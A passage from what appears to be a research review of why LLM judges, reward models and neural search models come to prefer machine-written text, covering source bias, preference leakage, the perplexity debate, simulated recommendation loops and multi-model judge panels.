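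A grader's verdicts on a few questions could also teach a model a general rule. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. Yue and Vance used a grader about as lenient as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those twelve. When the grader accepted the twelve answers, the trained model refused to answer 5% of questions about other former-state capitals it had known, compared with 90% when the grader rejected them.

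That experiment concerned refusals, not prose style, but it makes the low DPO score less reassuring. A model can learn a broad rule from few verdicts if they all depend on a feature it can detect in the question or in its own answer, and style is such a feature. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, the judge passed on a preference for elephants through an even narrower channel, scoring only lists of invented words or numbers. Repeated rounds of DPO can also amplify a tendency.

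In practice the two routes work together. In NVIDIA's chat training, SFT had given the answers GLM-5's style before the grader scored them, so the grader had plenty of that style to reward.

### Passing on the judge's preference

Li's study used the student models only as writers, never as judges, so it can't show whether they also acquired their teachers' preferences.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their models as writers and as judges. For the judging test, they showed each version pairs of stories by the other model family and asked which was better. Training made the models' own writing much more predictable, but the best estimates put the growth in their preference for the more predictable story below one percentage point. These estimates are imprecise because the study used only ten writing prompts, and growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair remains possible. The trained judges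 did become more sensitive to a story's length and to which story came first.

Training a judge directly on another judge's verdicts can lead it to favour the older judge's answers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined small judges trained to reproduce GPT-4's judgments. One of them, based on Mistral 7B, favoured GPT-4's answers even when they were worse. It tended to reward vividness and displays of knowledge, both typical of GPT-4, and to overlook that an answer was off topic. GPT-4's choices and its written explanations both contributed to the bias. This is better evidence for inherited preference than anything in Li's study, and it suggests that training a new judge on an old judge's labels is more likely to pass on such a bias than only training a model to write from the old model's prose.

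None of these experiments measured a preference for machine text over human text. In product, paper and film comparisons that did include human text, Żatuchin detected no extra preference by models for their own text, though a preference of 3.4 percentage points would probably have shown up. In the AlpacaEval example, the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini was 18 points. Both results can be right, because differences between the models' prose have more influence when all the texts are machine-written, as in Fein and colleagues' comparisons. A short product description also gives a model less room for its own mannerisms than a long chat answer does.

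### Calibration and separate judges

Li and colleagues tried five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and the pairs included answers from its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. To measure the bias, the team looked at pairs in which people had preferred the other answer and calculated how often GPT-4 chose the one from the model it was suspected of favouring. They then subtracted the rate of the opposite mistake, so a judge that made both mistakes equally often would score zero.

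| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, the only remedy with a large effect, estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons and adjusts its verdicts to compensate. It needs reference comparisons that resemble the ones being judged, and the team tested it on finished answers, not as a reward in training. A writing model trained against the corrected scores could start producing kinds of answers for which the correction no longer works. Paraphrasing didn't help here, although rewriting had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment, so its benefit may depend on the judge or on what the rewrite removes.

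*CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge from the same company as the model under test. This prevents a company's models from grading each other, but it would still allow the situation that Li and colleagues created, in which GPT-4o judges a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers. To exclude that judge, an evaluator would have to know the source of the training data, which developers often don't disclose.

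*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to train a ranking model and a different one to evaluate it. The two judges may still have learned from some of the same pretraining text, although their scores on a control dataset were almost uncorrelated. Using separate judges makes the final evaluation more trustworthy, but it doesn't change what the ranking model learned from the first judge. A later model trained on the ranking model's output still picks up that style.

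## Search models that learn to prefer machine text from training data

Search models also score text, and they allow a cleaner experiment than chat models do. Researchers can train one copy of a model on human passages and another on machine rewrites of the same passages, then check which version of a passage each copy ranks higher.

These models are dense retrievers, which convert each query and passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training moves a query's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it and away from others. To search, the retriever ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's, usually measured by the dot product. Most of the retrievers discussed here started as BERT or a close variant, small language models with roughly 110 million parameters that learned to fill in missing words.

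### Source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, found that neural search models rank machine-written passages above human passages with the same meaning, and called this source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts (the SciFact collection) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K) without showing it any search queries. The researchers and their colleagues compared 100 pairs blind. A majority judged the two versions equally relevant in 99 pairs and equally well written in 88.

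The team mixed both versions into one collection and ran the test queries. Let $H$ be the percentage of queries for which a relevant human passage came first, and $M$ the percentage for which a relevant machine passage did. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - M}{(H + M)/2} \times 100$$

The score runs from −200 to 200, with negative values meaning a preference for machine text. At −100, machine passages come first three times as often as human ones. All four dense retrievers favoured machine text on both collections, with scores between −7 and −52. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, scored +24 and +17. People wrote both the queries and the original passages, so the queries probably shared more words with those passages than with the machine ones.

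### Training one retriever on both versions

All four dense retrievers had trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people had labelled as relevant, so the preference could have come from that training or from the language models they were built on. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) separated the two possibilities by starting from unsupervised retrievers, which had learned without relevance labels, for instance by matching pairs of texts from the web.

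Researchers trained separate copies of each retriever on the human passages from the collection being tested, on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages, or on MS MARCO. The table gives Relative Δ for the top result.

| Retriever and collection | Before | After human passages | After machine rewrites | After MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | +96.4 | −49.7 | −22.6 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | +43.7 | −5.7 | −17.2 |
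| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +46.4 | +16.1 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 | −5.3 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −16.5 | −57.1 | −25.5 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −10.0 | −16.7 | −37.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | +17.1 | −24.5 | −75.9 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 | −71.4 |

Before this training, half of the scores favoured machine text and half favoured human text, so pretraining alone doesn't explain source bias.

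The comparison between training on human passages and training on machine rewrites is the most informative, because the starting model, queries and settings were the same and only the wording differed. Training on rewrites moved the score towards machine text in all eight rows, and in seven the retriever ended up favouring it. After training on human passages, Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first for 41.7% of NQ320K queries and a relevant machine passage first for 14.6%. After training on rewrites, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Retrievers don't generate text, so the model learned this preference without learning a writing style.

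However, Llama 2 wrote the rewrites for both training and testing, so the retrievers may have learned to favour Llama 2's prose in particular. The training and test queries also draw on the same collection, so the retrievers could have learned the wording of individual passages. A test on new passages rewritten by a different model would rule out both explanations.

After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight scores favoured machine text, but the shift was less consistent than Xion and Nejdl describe. Three scores moved towards human text, all from strong initial preferences for machine text, and the average hardly changed, from −27 to −31. Some scores also rest on very few queries, because both AugTriever models rarely ranked a relevant SciFact passage first after this training. The score of −75.9, for example, comes from a test of 300 queries in which the model ranked a relevant human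 passage first for 9 and a relevant machine passage first for 20.

### How human labels can favour machine text

MS MARCO dates from 2016, long before LLM chatbots, so its passages can't have taught retrievers to prefer chatbot prose by exposing them to it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* and test it on a larger scale, with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets.

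The score for each query is the share of human passages in the top five results minus the share of machine passages, with higher-ranked results given more weight. A score of −0.1 means that machine passages held 55% of the weight. Unlike Relative Δ, this score also counts irrelevant passages.

| Retrievers | Retriever–dataset combinations that favoured machine text |
|---|---|
| Five trained mainly on relevance labels | 70 of 70 |
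| Five general-purpose models | 29 of 70 |
| Three unsupervised models | 16 of 42 |
| The same three after training on MS MARCO | 38 of 42 |

The five retrievers in the first row averaged about −0.10, a modest but remarkably consistent preference, even allowing for three of the datasets sharing the same passages. The last two rows are stronger evidence about the cause, because the underlying models are the same. As in the smaller study, some retrievers that had strongly favoured machine text moved back towards human text. Training on MS MARCO seems to bring retrievers to a moderate preference for machine text, whatever their starting preference.

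The results for the general-purpose models are harder to interpret because some of these models were also trained on relevance labels. One favoured machine text on 13 datasets and another on only two. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the finished version of E5 favoured machine text in one of the two studies and human text in the other. The studies used different measures and sets of passages, so these results may not contradict each other.

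Huang and colleagues then compared the MS MARCO passages that people had labelled relevant with the rest of the collection. The relevant passages had lower perplexity, by about 0.21 standard deviations. They also used slightly rarer words, scoring 0.05 standard deviations higher on inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that few documents contain. Llama 2's rewrites differed from the human originals in the same two ways, by 0.27 and 0.15 standard deviations. People chose the passages because they answered the query, but such passages tend to be edited, factual prose, so they resemble machine text a little more than the average web passage does.

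The researchers found a similar overlap inside the retrievers. They calculated the average direction from a human passage's vector to the vector of its rewrite, and the average direction from an unlabelled MS MARCO passage to a relevant one on a similar topic. For most datasets, the two directions were much closer than expected by chance.

The training method explains why a retriever would use such a difference. In contrastive learning, the retriever sees a query $q$, a relevant passage $d^+$ and some "negatives" $d^-_j$, which are passages it should score lower. Training minimises

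$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,d^-_j)}}$$

where $s$ is the retriever's score. The ideal score turns out to be the logarithm of how much more probable a passage is among the relevant ones than among the negatives. If a passage has meaning $m$ and surface features $a$, such as predictability, that score splits in two:

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_+(m \mid q)}{p_-(m \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_+(a \mid q, m)}{p_-(a \mid q, m)} + C(q)$$

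Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are probabilities among relevant passages and negatives, and $C(q)$ is the same for every passage. The second term is zero only if surface features are equally common among relevant passages and negatives with the same meaning. Suppose 60% of relevant passages have a smooth, edited style, compared with 50% of negatives with the same meaning. A passage in that style then scores about 0.41 higher than an equally relevant passage in a rougher style, because $\log(0.6/0.5) - \log(0.4/0.5) \approx 0.41$.

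Scoring passages partly by style works on the training data, because the style helps to identify relevant passages. It becomes a mistake when a language model rewrites a passage in that style, which raises the score without making the passage more relevant. The argument shows that a shortcut can arise, but not how large the effect will be in a real retriever, which never reaches the ideal score.

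### Two remedies

If the shortcut comes from a difference between relevant passages and negatives, drawing both from the same pool should weaken it. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO with four kinds of negatives. Accuracy here is NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first five results.

| Negatives | Average preference | Accuracy |
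|---|---|---|
| Random answers to other queries | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Answers to other queries that share the most keywords with this one | −0.023 | 0.478 |
| Random answers to other queries, plus a similar passage from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only a similar passage from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

The second row controls for the difficulty of the negatives, which is known to make retrievers more accurate and could also have caused the bias. Difficult negatives from the pool of relevant passages produced no more bias than random ones, which suggests that the choice of pool was the cause. The averages overstate how well the remedy works, because preferences in opposite directions cancel out. Ignoring direction, the mean size of the preference fell by about half, from 0.099 with the mixed negatives to 0.050 with random answers, and the gap was similar when the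 team repeated the training.

This result might also explain why the studies conflict. A public retriever trained only on Natural Questions favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, averaging −0.263. But all four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text after training on the human passages of NQ320K, which come from the same source. The public retriever learned from difficult negatives as well as random ones. Xion and Nejdl don't mention difficult negatives, and if their only negatives were answers to other queries, their retrievers had little chance to learn the shortcut. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

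The other remedy works on a finished retriever. Huang and colleagues took the average direction from human passages to their rewrites, scaled it to a vector $n$ of length 1, and removed that component from each passage's vector $v$:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot n)\,n$$

They estimated $n$ from 1,100 pairs of passages, none from the dataset being tested. Across the 14 datasets, the correction reduced the average preference to between 13% and 68% of its original size, depending on the retriever. When Qwen3-32B wrote the rewrites instead of Llama 2, the correction reduced the preference in 23 of 25 combinations. The correction takes little compute but leaves much of the bias, probably because rewriting changes different passages in different ways. For one FEVER passage, the change went slightly against the average direction.

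Part of the original bias may also have been a preference for short passages, since Llama 2's rewrites were usually shorter than the originals. The team had Qwen2.5-7B write longer versions, which averaged 3% to 45% longer than the human passages. The five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but their average preference fell from about −0.10 to −0.05. The change of rewriting model may have contributed to the drop.

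### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity itself raises a passage's score and so causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable, lower-perplexity rewrites, and the retriever ANCE gave those rewrites higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

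This is their best evidence, since a machine wrote every version and human annotators found little difference in quality. But temperature affects other things besides predictability, such as how rare the words are, and a correlation between averages at a few temperatures is weak evidence about individual passages.

They also estimated the effect with a two-stage regression, which uses a passage's source, human or machine, to isolate variation in perplexity. With a single two-valued variable like this, the method comes down to a ratio of differences between averages:

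$$\hat\beta = \frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}} - \bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average relevance score and $\bar P$ the average perplexity. Machine text has lower perplexity, so the denominator is negative, and $\hat\beta$ will be negative for any retriever that scores machine text higher, whatever its reason. If the retriever actually preferred shorter passages or rarer words, the regression would give exactly the same number. It measures source bias in units of perplexity but doesn't show that perplexity is the cause.

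Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under simplifying assumptions, a change to a passage's vector that makes its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score. A retriever built on a language model would therefore inherit the bias. A problem for this account is that many of the unsupervised retrievers favour human text, even though they are built on similar language models.

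Xion and Nejdl tested the explanation passage by passage. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to their retrievers to measure how predictable a text was to each one, then checked whether the more predictable of two versions scored higher. It did so close to 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Contriever's rate on SciFact was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% after. However, the layer was made for the original BERT, so its predictions may no longer measure perplexity well after training has changed the rest of a retriever's network.

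Huang and colleagues found a very weak correlation between perplexity and score, in the expected direction. Over 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, it ranged from −0.021 to −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variance in score. Most of those pairs involve passages with different content, where relevance dominates the score, so perplexity could still matter more between passages with the same content.

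Wang and colleagues also built a correction that subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score. On one dataset it changed ANCE's Relative Δ from −21 to +35, so it can overshoot badly. In a direct comparison, it left 64.5% of the bias, while the vector-based correction left 51.2%. Its partial success doesn't settle the dispute, because subtracting anything more typical of machine text would reduce the bias. Perplexity is probably one sign of the edited, regular style that relevance labels reward, and there is little evidence that it is the whole cause.

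### A simulated recommendation loop

These experiments trained each retriever once, whereas *Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) simulated what happens when a system's choices become its next training data. Language models rewrote the descriptions of Amazon products in three categories (health, beauty and sports). Recommendation models trained only on the human descriptions already ranked ChatGPT's versions higher in 21 of 24 combinations of model and category, although human annotators showed no clear preference about which product to buy.

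The loop then ran as follows:

1. The recommender ranked a mixture of human and machine descriptions.
2. Simulated users clicked on products according to their position in the ranking.
3. The share of machine descriptions in those clicks set their share in the users' histories.
4. The team retrained the recommender on the new clicks and histories, then repeated the process.

Over ten rounds, the preference for machine descriptions grew and then levelled off. On the beauty products, even models that had started with a slight preference for human descriptions developed a growing preference for machine ones. This is literally entrenchment, because the system's own choices strengthened its preference from round to round.

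The simulation's design made that outcome likely, though. In the main version, users clicked only on the top result and had no preferences of their own, so nothing could correct an early lean towards machine text. Three other models of user behaviour, which had learned from data, gave similar results. Real customers might react differently to a hundred descriptions in the same style. The machine descriptions also stayed the same throughout, and no language model learned from the clicks, so the simulation doesn't test whether the feedback loop would also change how language models write.

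Zhou and colleagues largely prevented the preference for machine text from growing by adding a penalty whenever the recommender gave a description and its rewrite different scores. Earlier corrections had pushed the system further towards human text with each round of training until human descriptions dominated, so the effect of a correction can evidently build up too, even if it looks harmless in a single round.

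### What carries over to language-model judges

The explanation based on training labels carries over best, at least to reward models. With a single negative example, the contrastive formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models. Any style that is more common among preferred answers than among equally good rejected ones can therefore raise an answer's reward, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found such imbalances in the Skywork data. Human labels on human text can produce the preference for machine style, so removing machine text from a grader's training data wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Whether a reward model will favor machine style is harder to predict than for a search model, because most reward-model data compare two machine answers. The argument is only suggestive for prompted LLM judges, which may never have been trained on comparisons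 in this form.

The effect sizes probably don't carry over. These retrievers are thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, and they judge relevance, not writing quality. They also compress a passage into a vector before seeing the query. The bias doesn't seem to require this compression, because Dai and colleagues found an even stronger preference in re-rankers, which read the query and the passage together, as a judge would. One of them, monoT5, scored −67 on SciFact.

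Language models can also use authorship labels, which these tests didn't include. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which three language models were told who wrote each source document. They could favour documents labelled as human-written when attributing their answers. A judge might therefore prefer both machine style and a human byline.

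These experiments are also limited to fairly light editing, since Llama 2's rewrites typically kept about 80% of the original words in SciFact and 60% in NQ320K. Retrievers favoured Qwen3-32B's rewrites by a similar amount, which suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to Llama 2. But an answer that a 2026 model writes from scratch can differ from a human one in its choice of points and structure as well as its wording. Retraining a language-model judge on human and machine text, then testing it on text from models not used in its training, comes closer to that situation.

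## Judges retrained on human text, one model's text or several models' text

Retraining also changes the preferences of language-model judges, though the results are harder to interpret than those for search models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers written by people, by one model or by several models, then had each version compare human and machine summaries of news articles. Unlike retrievers, which learn to rank passages, these judges learned only to write answers, so any change in their judging was a side effect of that training.

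### The training sets and the test

The training questions came from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt set a tenth aside for testing and made several versions of the rest, one of which kept the human answers. A Llama 3.1 model answered every question in the single-source versions, but only a quarter of them in the multi-source versions, where three other models answered a quarter each. The machine answers came in small, medium and large sets, named for the size of the models that wrote them. The large multi-source set combined Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

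The training used supervised fine-tuning and involved no AI feedback. It was done with low-rank adapters, a low-compute method that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of extra ones.

For the test, four models of about the judge's size summarised 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and the published human summaries made a fifth set. The judge saw every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders and answered "A" or "B" for the better one. The score for summary A uses the probabilities the judge gave to the two answers:

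$$S_A = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}, \qquad S_B = 1 - S_A$$

The pro-synthetic bias (PSB) is the average score of the machine summaries minus the average score of the human ones:

$$\text{PSB} = \bar S_{\text{synthetic}} - S_{\text{human}}$$

The two scores in a pair sum to 1 and each source is compared with four others, so the five sources' average scores always sum to 2.5. PSB therefore equals $0.625 - 1.25\,S_{\text{human}}$. It is 0 when a judge treats human and machine summaries equally, and reaches its maximum of 0.625 when the human summaries score 0 in every pair.

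In a separate test, the judges rated each summary on its own from 1 to 5. The table shows PSB for the pairs, and the average machine rating minus the average human rating.

| Answers used in training | 8B judge, pairs | 8B judge, ratings | 70B judge, pairs | 70B judge, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.57 | 0.620 | 1.06 |
| Llama, small | 0.368 | 0.65 | 0.598 | 1.20 |
| Several models, small | 0.309 | 0.53 | 0.488 | 1.09 |
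| Llama, medium | – | – | 0.613 | 1.20 |
| Several models, medium | – | – | 0.608 | 1.42 |
| Llama, large | – | – | 0.613 | 1.23 |
| Several models, large | – | – | 0.613 | 1.44 |
| Human | −0.013 | 0.44 | 0.498 | 0.83 |

### Why the fall in preference is hard to interpret

Both judges started with an extreme preference against the human summaries, giving them an average score of 0.05 (8B judge) and 0.004 (70B judge). After training on human answers, the judges gave them averages of 0.51 and 0.10, respectively.

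None of the machine-written training sets raised the preference in the pairs, but this is weak evidence against entrenchment. The 70B judge began at 0.620 on a scale that ends at 0.625, so its score could hardly have risen. The ratings had more room to move, and the gap between those for machine and human summaries grew after training on seven of the eight machine-written sets. It grew most after training on answers by several large models, which raised the judge's average rating for machine summaries from 4.38 to 4.75 and left its average for human summaries at about 3.3. Schaffelder and Gatt give the ratings less weight than the pairs and don't discuss this increase.

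The 8B judge fell from 0.558 to 0.368 after training on Llama 8B's own answers, which is odd because those answers can't have taught it much new about style. Fine-tuning itself probably caused some of the fall, perhaps by making the model less decisive when it has to answer with a single letter. If so, the same effect inflates the apparent benefit of the other training sets, and it's safer to compare the retrained judges with each other than with the original model.

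After training on human answers, the 8B judge seems to have largely lost the ability to compare two summaries, so its even score may not mean that it had become fair. It gave all five sources between 0.49 and 0.51. A judge that ignored the summaries would also give every source 0.5, since showing each pair in both orders cancels a preference for "A" or "B". Before retraining, the 8B judge's scores for the four models had ranged from 0.49 for Falcon to 0.80 for Llama, and a judge that had only stopped penalising human prose would probably still have rated some of those models above others. The retrained judge also seems to have kept much of its preference for machine text, since it still rated human summaries 0.44 points below machine ones when scoring them one at a time.

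The 70B judge gives better evidence that human text can weaken the preference. After training on human answers, it still distinguished between the models, with scores from 0.43 for Command R+ to 0.68 for Qwen, and its preference for machine summaries fell on both measures. The gap in its ratings shrank by 22%, close to the 8B judge's 24%. A reduction of about a quarter is probably more realistic than the complete disappearance that the 8B judge's pairwise comparisons suggest.

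Even that estimate is uncertain, because the study trained each version only once and gives no margins of error for the preference scores. The human answers were also much shorter than the machine ones, averaging 79 tokens against 243, so the judges may have learned to penalize short answers less. The study also didn't have people rate the summaries. The human summaries in this dataset are the short highlights that news sites published with their articles, and some readers might well prefer a model's flowing paragraph.

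Both judges started as Meta's released chat models, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The experiment therefore tests whether further training on human or machine text shifts an existing preference, but it can't show whether machine text would create one in a model that had only been pretrained.

Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how predictable human answers were to each judge, which allows a rough check of whether models prefer text they can easily predict. The 8B judge's results fit this idea. Training on Llama's answers raised its average perplexity on human answers from 8.3 to 11.0, while training on several models' answers lowered it to 6.9 and training on human answers lowered it to 4.3. The gaps in ratings follow the same order. The 70B judge's results don't fit. The medium and large multi-source sets made human answers more predictable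 to it, lowering perplexity from 5.9 to 4.4 and 4.9 respectively, yet they produced the largest gaps in ratings. This is only an indirect test, because the perplexities come from Dolly answers, not the news summaries.

### Whether several source models are better than one

Training on answers by four small models left both judges with a weaker preference than training on Llama's answers alone, on both measures. With medium and large source models, using several models instead of one made almost no difference in the pairs, where the 70B judge was near the maximum either way, and widened the gap in ratings by about 0.2 points.

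Variety may not explain either result. Replacing three-quarters of Llama's answers with other models' answers also changes the length, quality and tone of the training data. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of these other differences. Training a separate judge on each of the other models' answers would help, because if the mixture's effect were just the average of the single-model effects, variety would not have contributed to it.

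Training on several models' text reduced self-preference slightly. In all four comparisons, Llama's score for preferring its own summaries over all others was lower after multi-source training than after single-source training. For the 70B judge with medium sources, for example, it was 0.126 instead of 0.179, while PSB fell only from 0.613 to 0.608. We would expect this if Llama's preference for its own prose were partly specific to Llama and its preference for machine prose were common to all the source models.

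### A taste that models share

Żatuchin tested for individual tastes in the data of Laurito and colleagues, whose five models served as both writers and selectors. The re-analysis splits up the share of choices $y_{ij}$ that selector $j$ gave to model $i$'s text:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i = j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the general appeal of model $i$'s text, $b_j$ is selector $j$'s general liking for machine text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $\gamma$ applies only when a model judges its own text. In a complete grid, $\gamma$ equals the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

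For products, those averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 0.013. Over products, papers and films together, the premium was 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. When Żatuchin reassigned which selector counted as each model's "own" in all 120 possible ways, 17 gave a premium at least as large. The estimate for films is the least certain, at 0.054 with an interval from −0.013 to 0.121.

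The shared preference is far larger, at 41 to 59 percentage points above the human rate for GPT-4's product descriptions. Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question of a shared preference is relevant to its business. Others can repeat the calculation because it uses public data.

Another study found a similar preference in smaller and mostly newer models. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine judges from six model families compare human and machine summaries of 562 articles, some from the news dataset that Schaffelder and Gatt used. They chose human summaries of about 100 words and asked the models for the same length, so length is unlikely to explain the result. They counted a choice only if the judge made it with the summaries in either order. All nine judges rarely chose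 the human summary. Most preferred machine summaries more strongly when they shared less wording with the human one, and they favoured even the summaries of a model with only 1 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B tended to pick the last summary and Mistral 7B the first, yet their preference for machine text was similar. Again, no people rated the summaries.

The shared preference doesn't extend to all kinds of writing. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared human and machine passages in various literary styles. When the passages were unlabeled, the models chose the machine one about half the time (49.5% in one test and 49.7% in another). Perhaps an assigned literary style keeps a model from writing its usual prose, so the passages contain little of the machine style that judges would otherwise prefer.

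Judges' preferences do differ when they compare machine-written texts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Like Malik and colleagues' work on reward models, the study compared how different judges treated the same answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Controlling for how predictable the answers were to each judge reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

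### How alike different models' writing is

Models can share a taste for machine style only if their writing has something in common. The best-known evidence that it does is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). In its main analysis, 25 models answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The team converted the answers into vectors and measured how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. For answers to the same request, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little diversity.

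*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and the similarity of those is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains.

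It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Of 750 metaphors for time written by 15 recent models, 80.5% compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

This dispute is less relevant to machine style than it appears, because the similarity measure mainly captures topic and ideas and hardly registers style. Two answers by the same model to different requests had a similarity of 0.111, and two answers by different models had a similarity of 0.109.

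Schaffelder and Gatt report that Llama 3.1 8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on answers by other small models and 7.0 on human answers. For the 70B version, the figures were 1.2, 2.1 and 5.4. On a logarithmic scale, other models' prose is about two-fifths of the way from Llama's own prose to human prose. Models therefore differ noticeably from each other, but another model's writing is still much more predictable to Llama than a person's. This is partly because the generation settings made the models avoid improbable words, which made their text easier for any model to predict.

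Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and contamination by synthetic text may cause the similarity, but they test neither. If models become more alike by training on one another's text, a possibility studied in theories of interacting models, the variety available to developers could shrink over time.

### What a mixed panel can cancel

A developer could also replace a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own model families and cost less than a seventh as much.

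A simple model explains which biases such a panel removes. Suppose judge $k$ scores text $y$ by its quality $q$, a taste $s$ common to all judges and an individual taste $u_k$. The average over $K$ judges is

$$\bar r(y) = q(y) + s(y) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k(y)$$

If the individual tastes are independent and equally strong, the variance of the last term falls in proportion to $1/K$, but adding judges does not reduce the shared taste $s$. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, Gemma's own-family advantage of 8.4 points would shrink to 2.1 once three outside judges had equal votes. If all four judges overrated machine style by the same amount, the panel would overrate it by that amount too.

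The same reasoning applies to training text from several models, which dilutes each model's own mannerisms but not the ones they all share.

Tests of panels have found that judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people per item as the standard. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

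$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. No number of similarly correlated judges could be equivalent to more than $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on tasks of the same kind and got only about two effective votes.

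Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of answer pairs from a standard test of reward models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07, so adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, so the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone.

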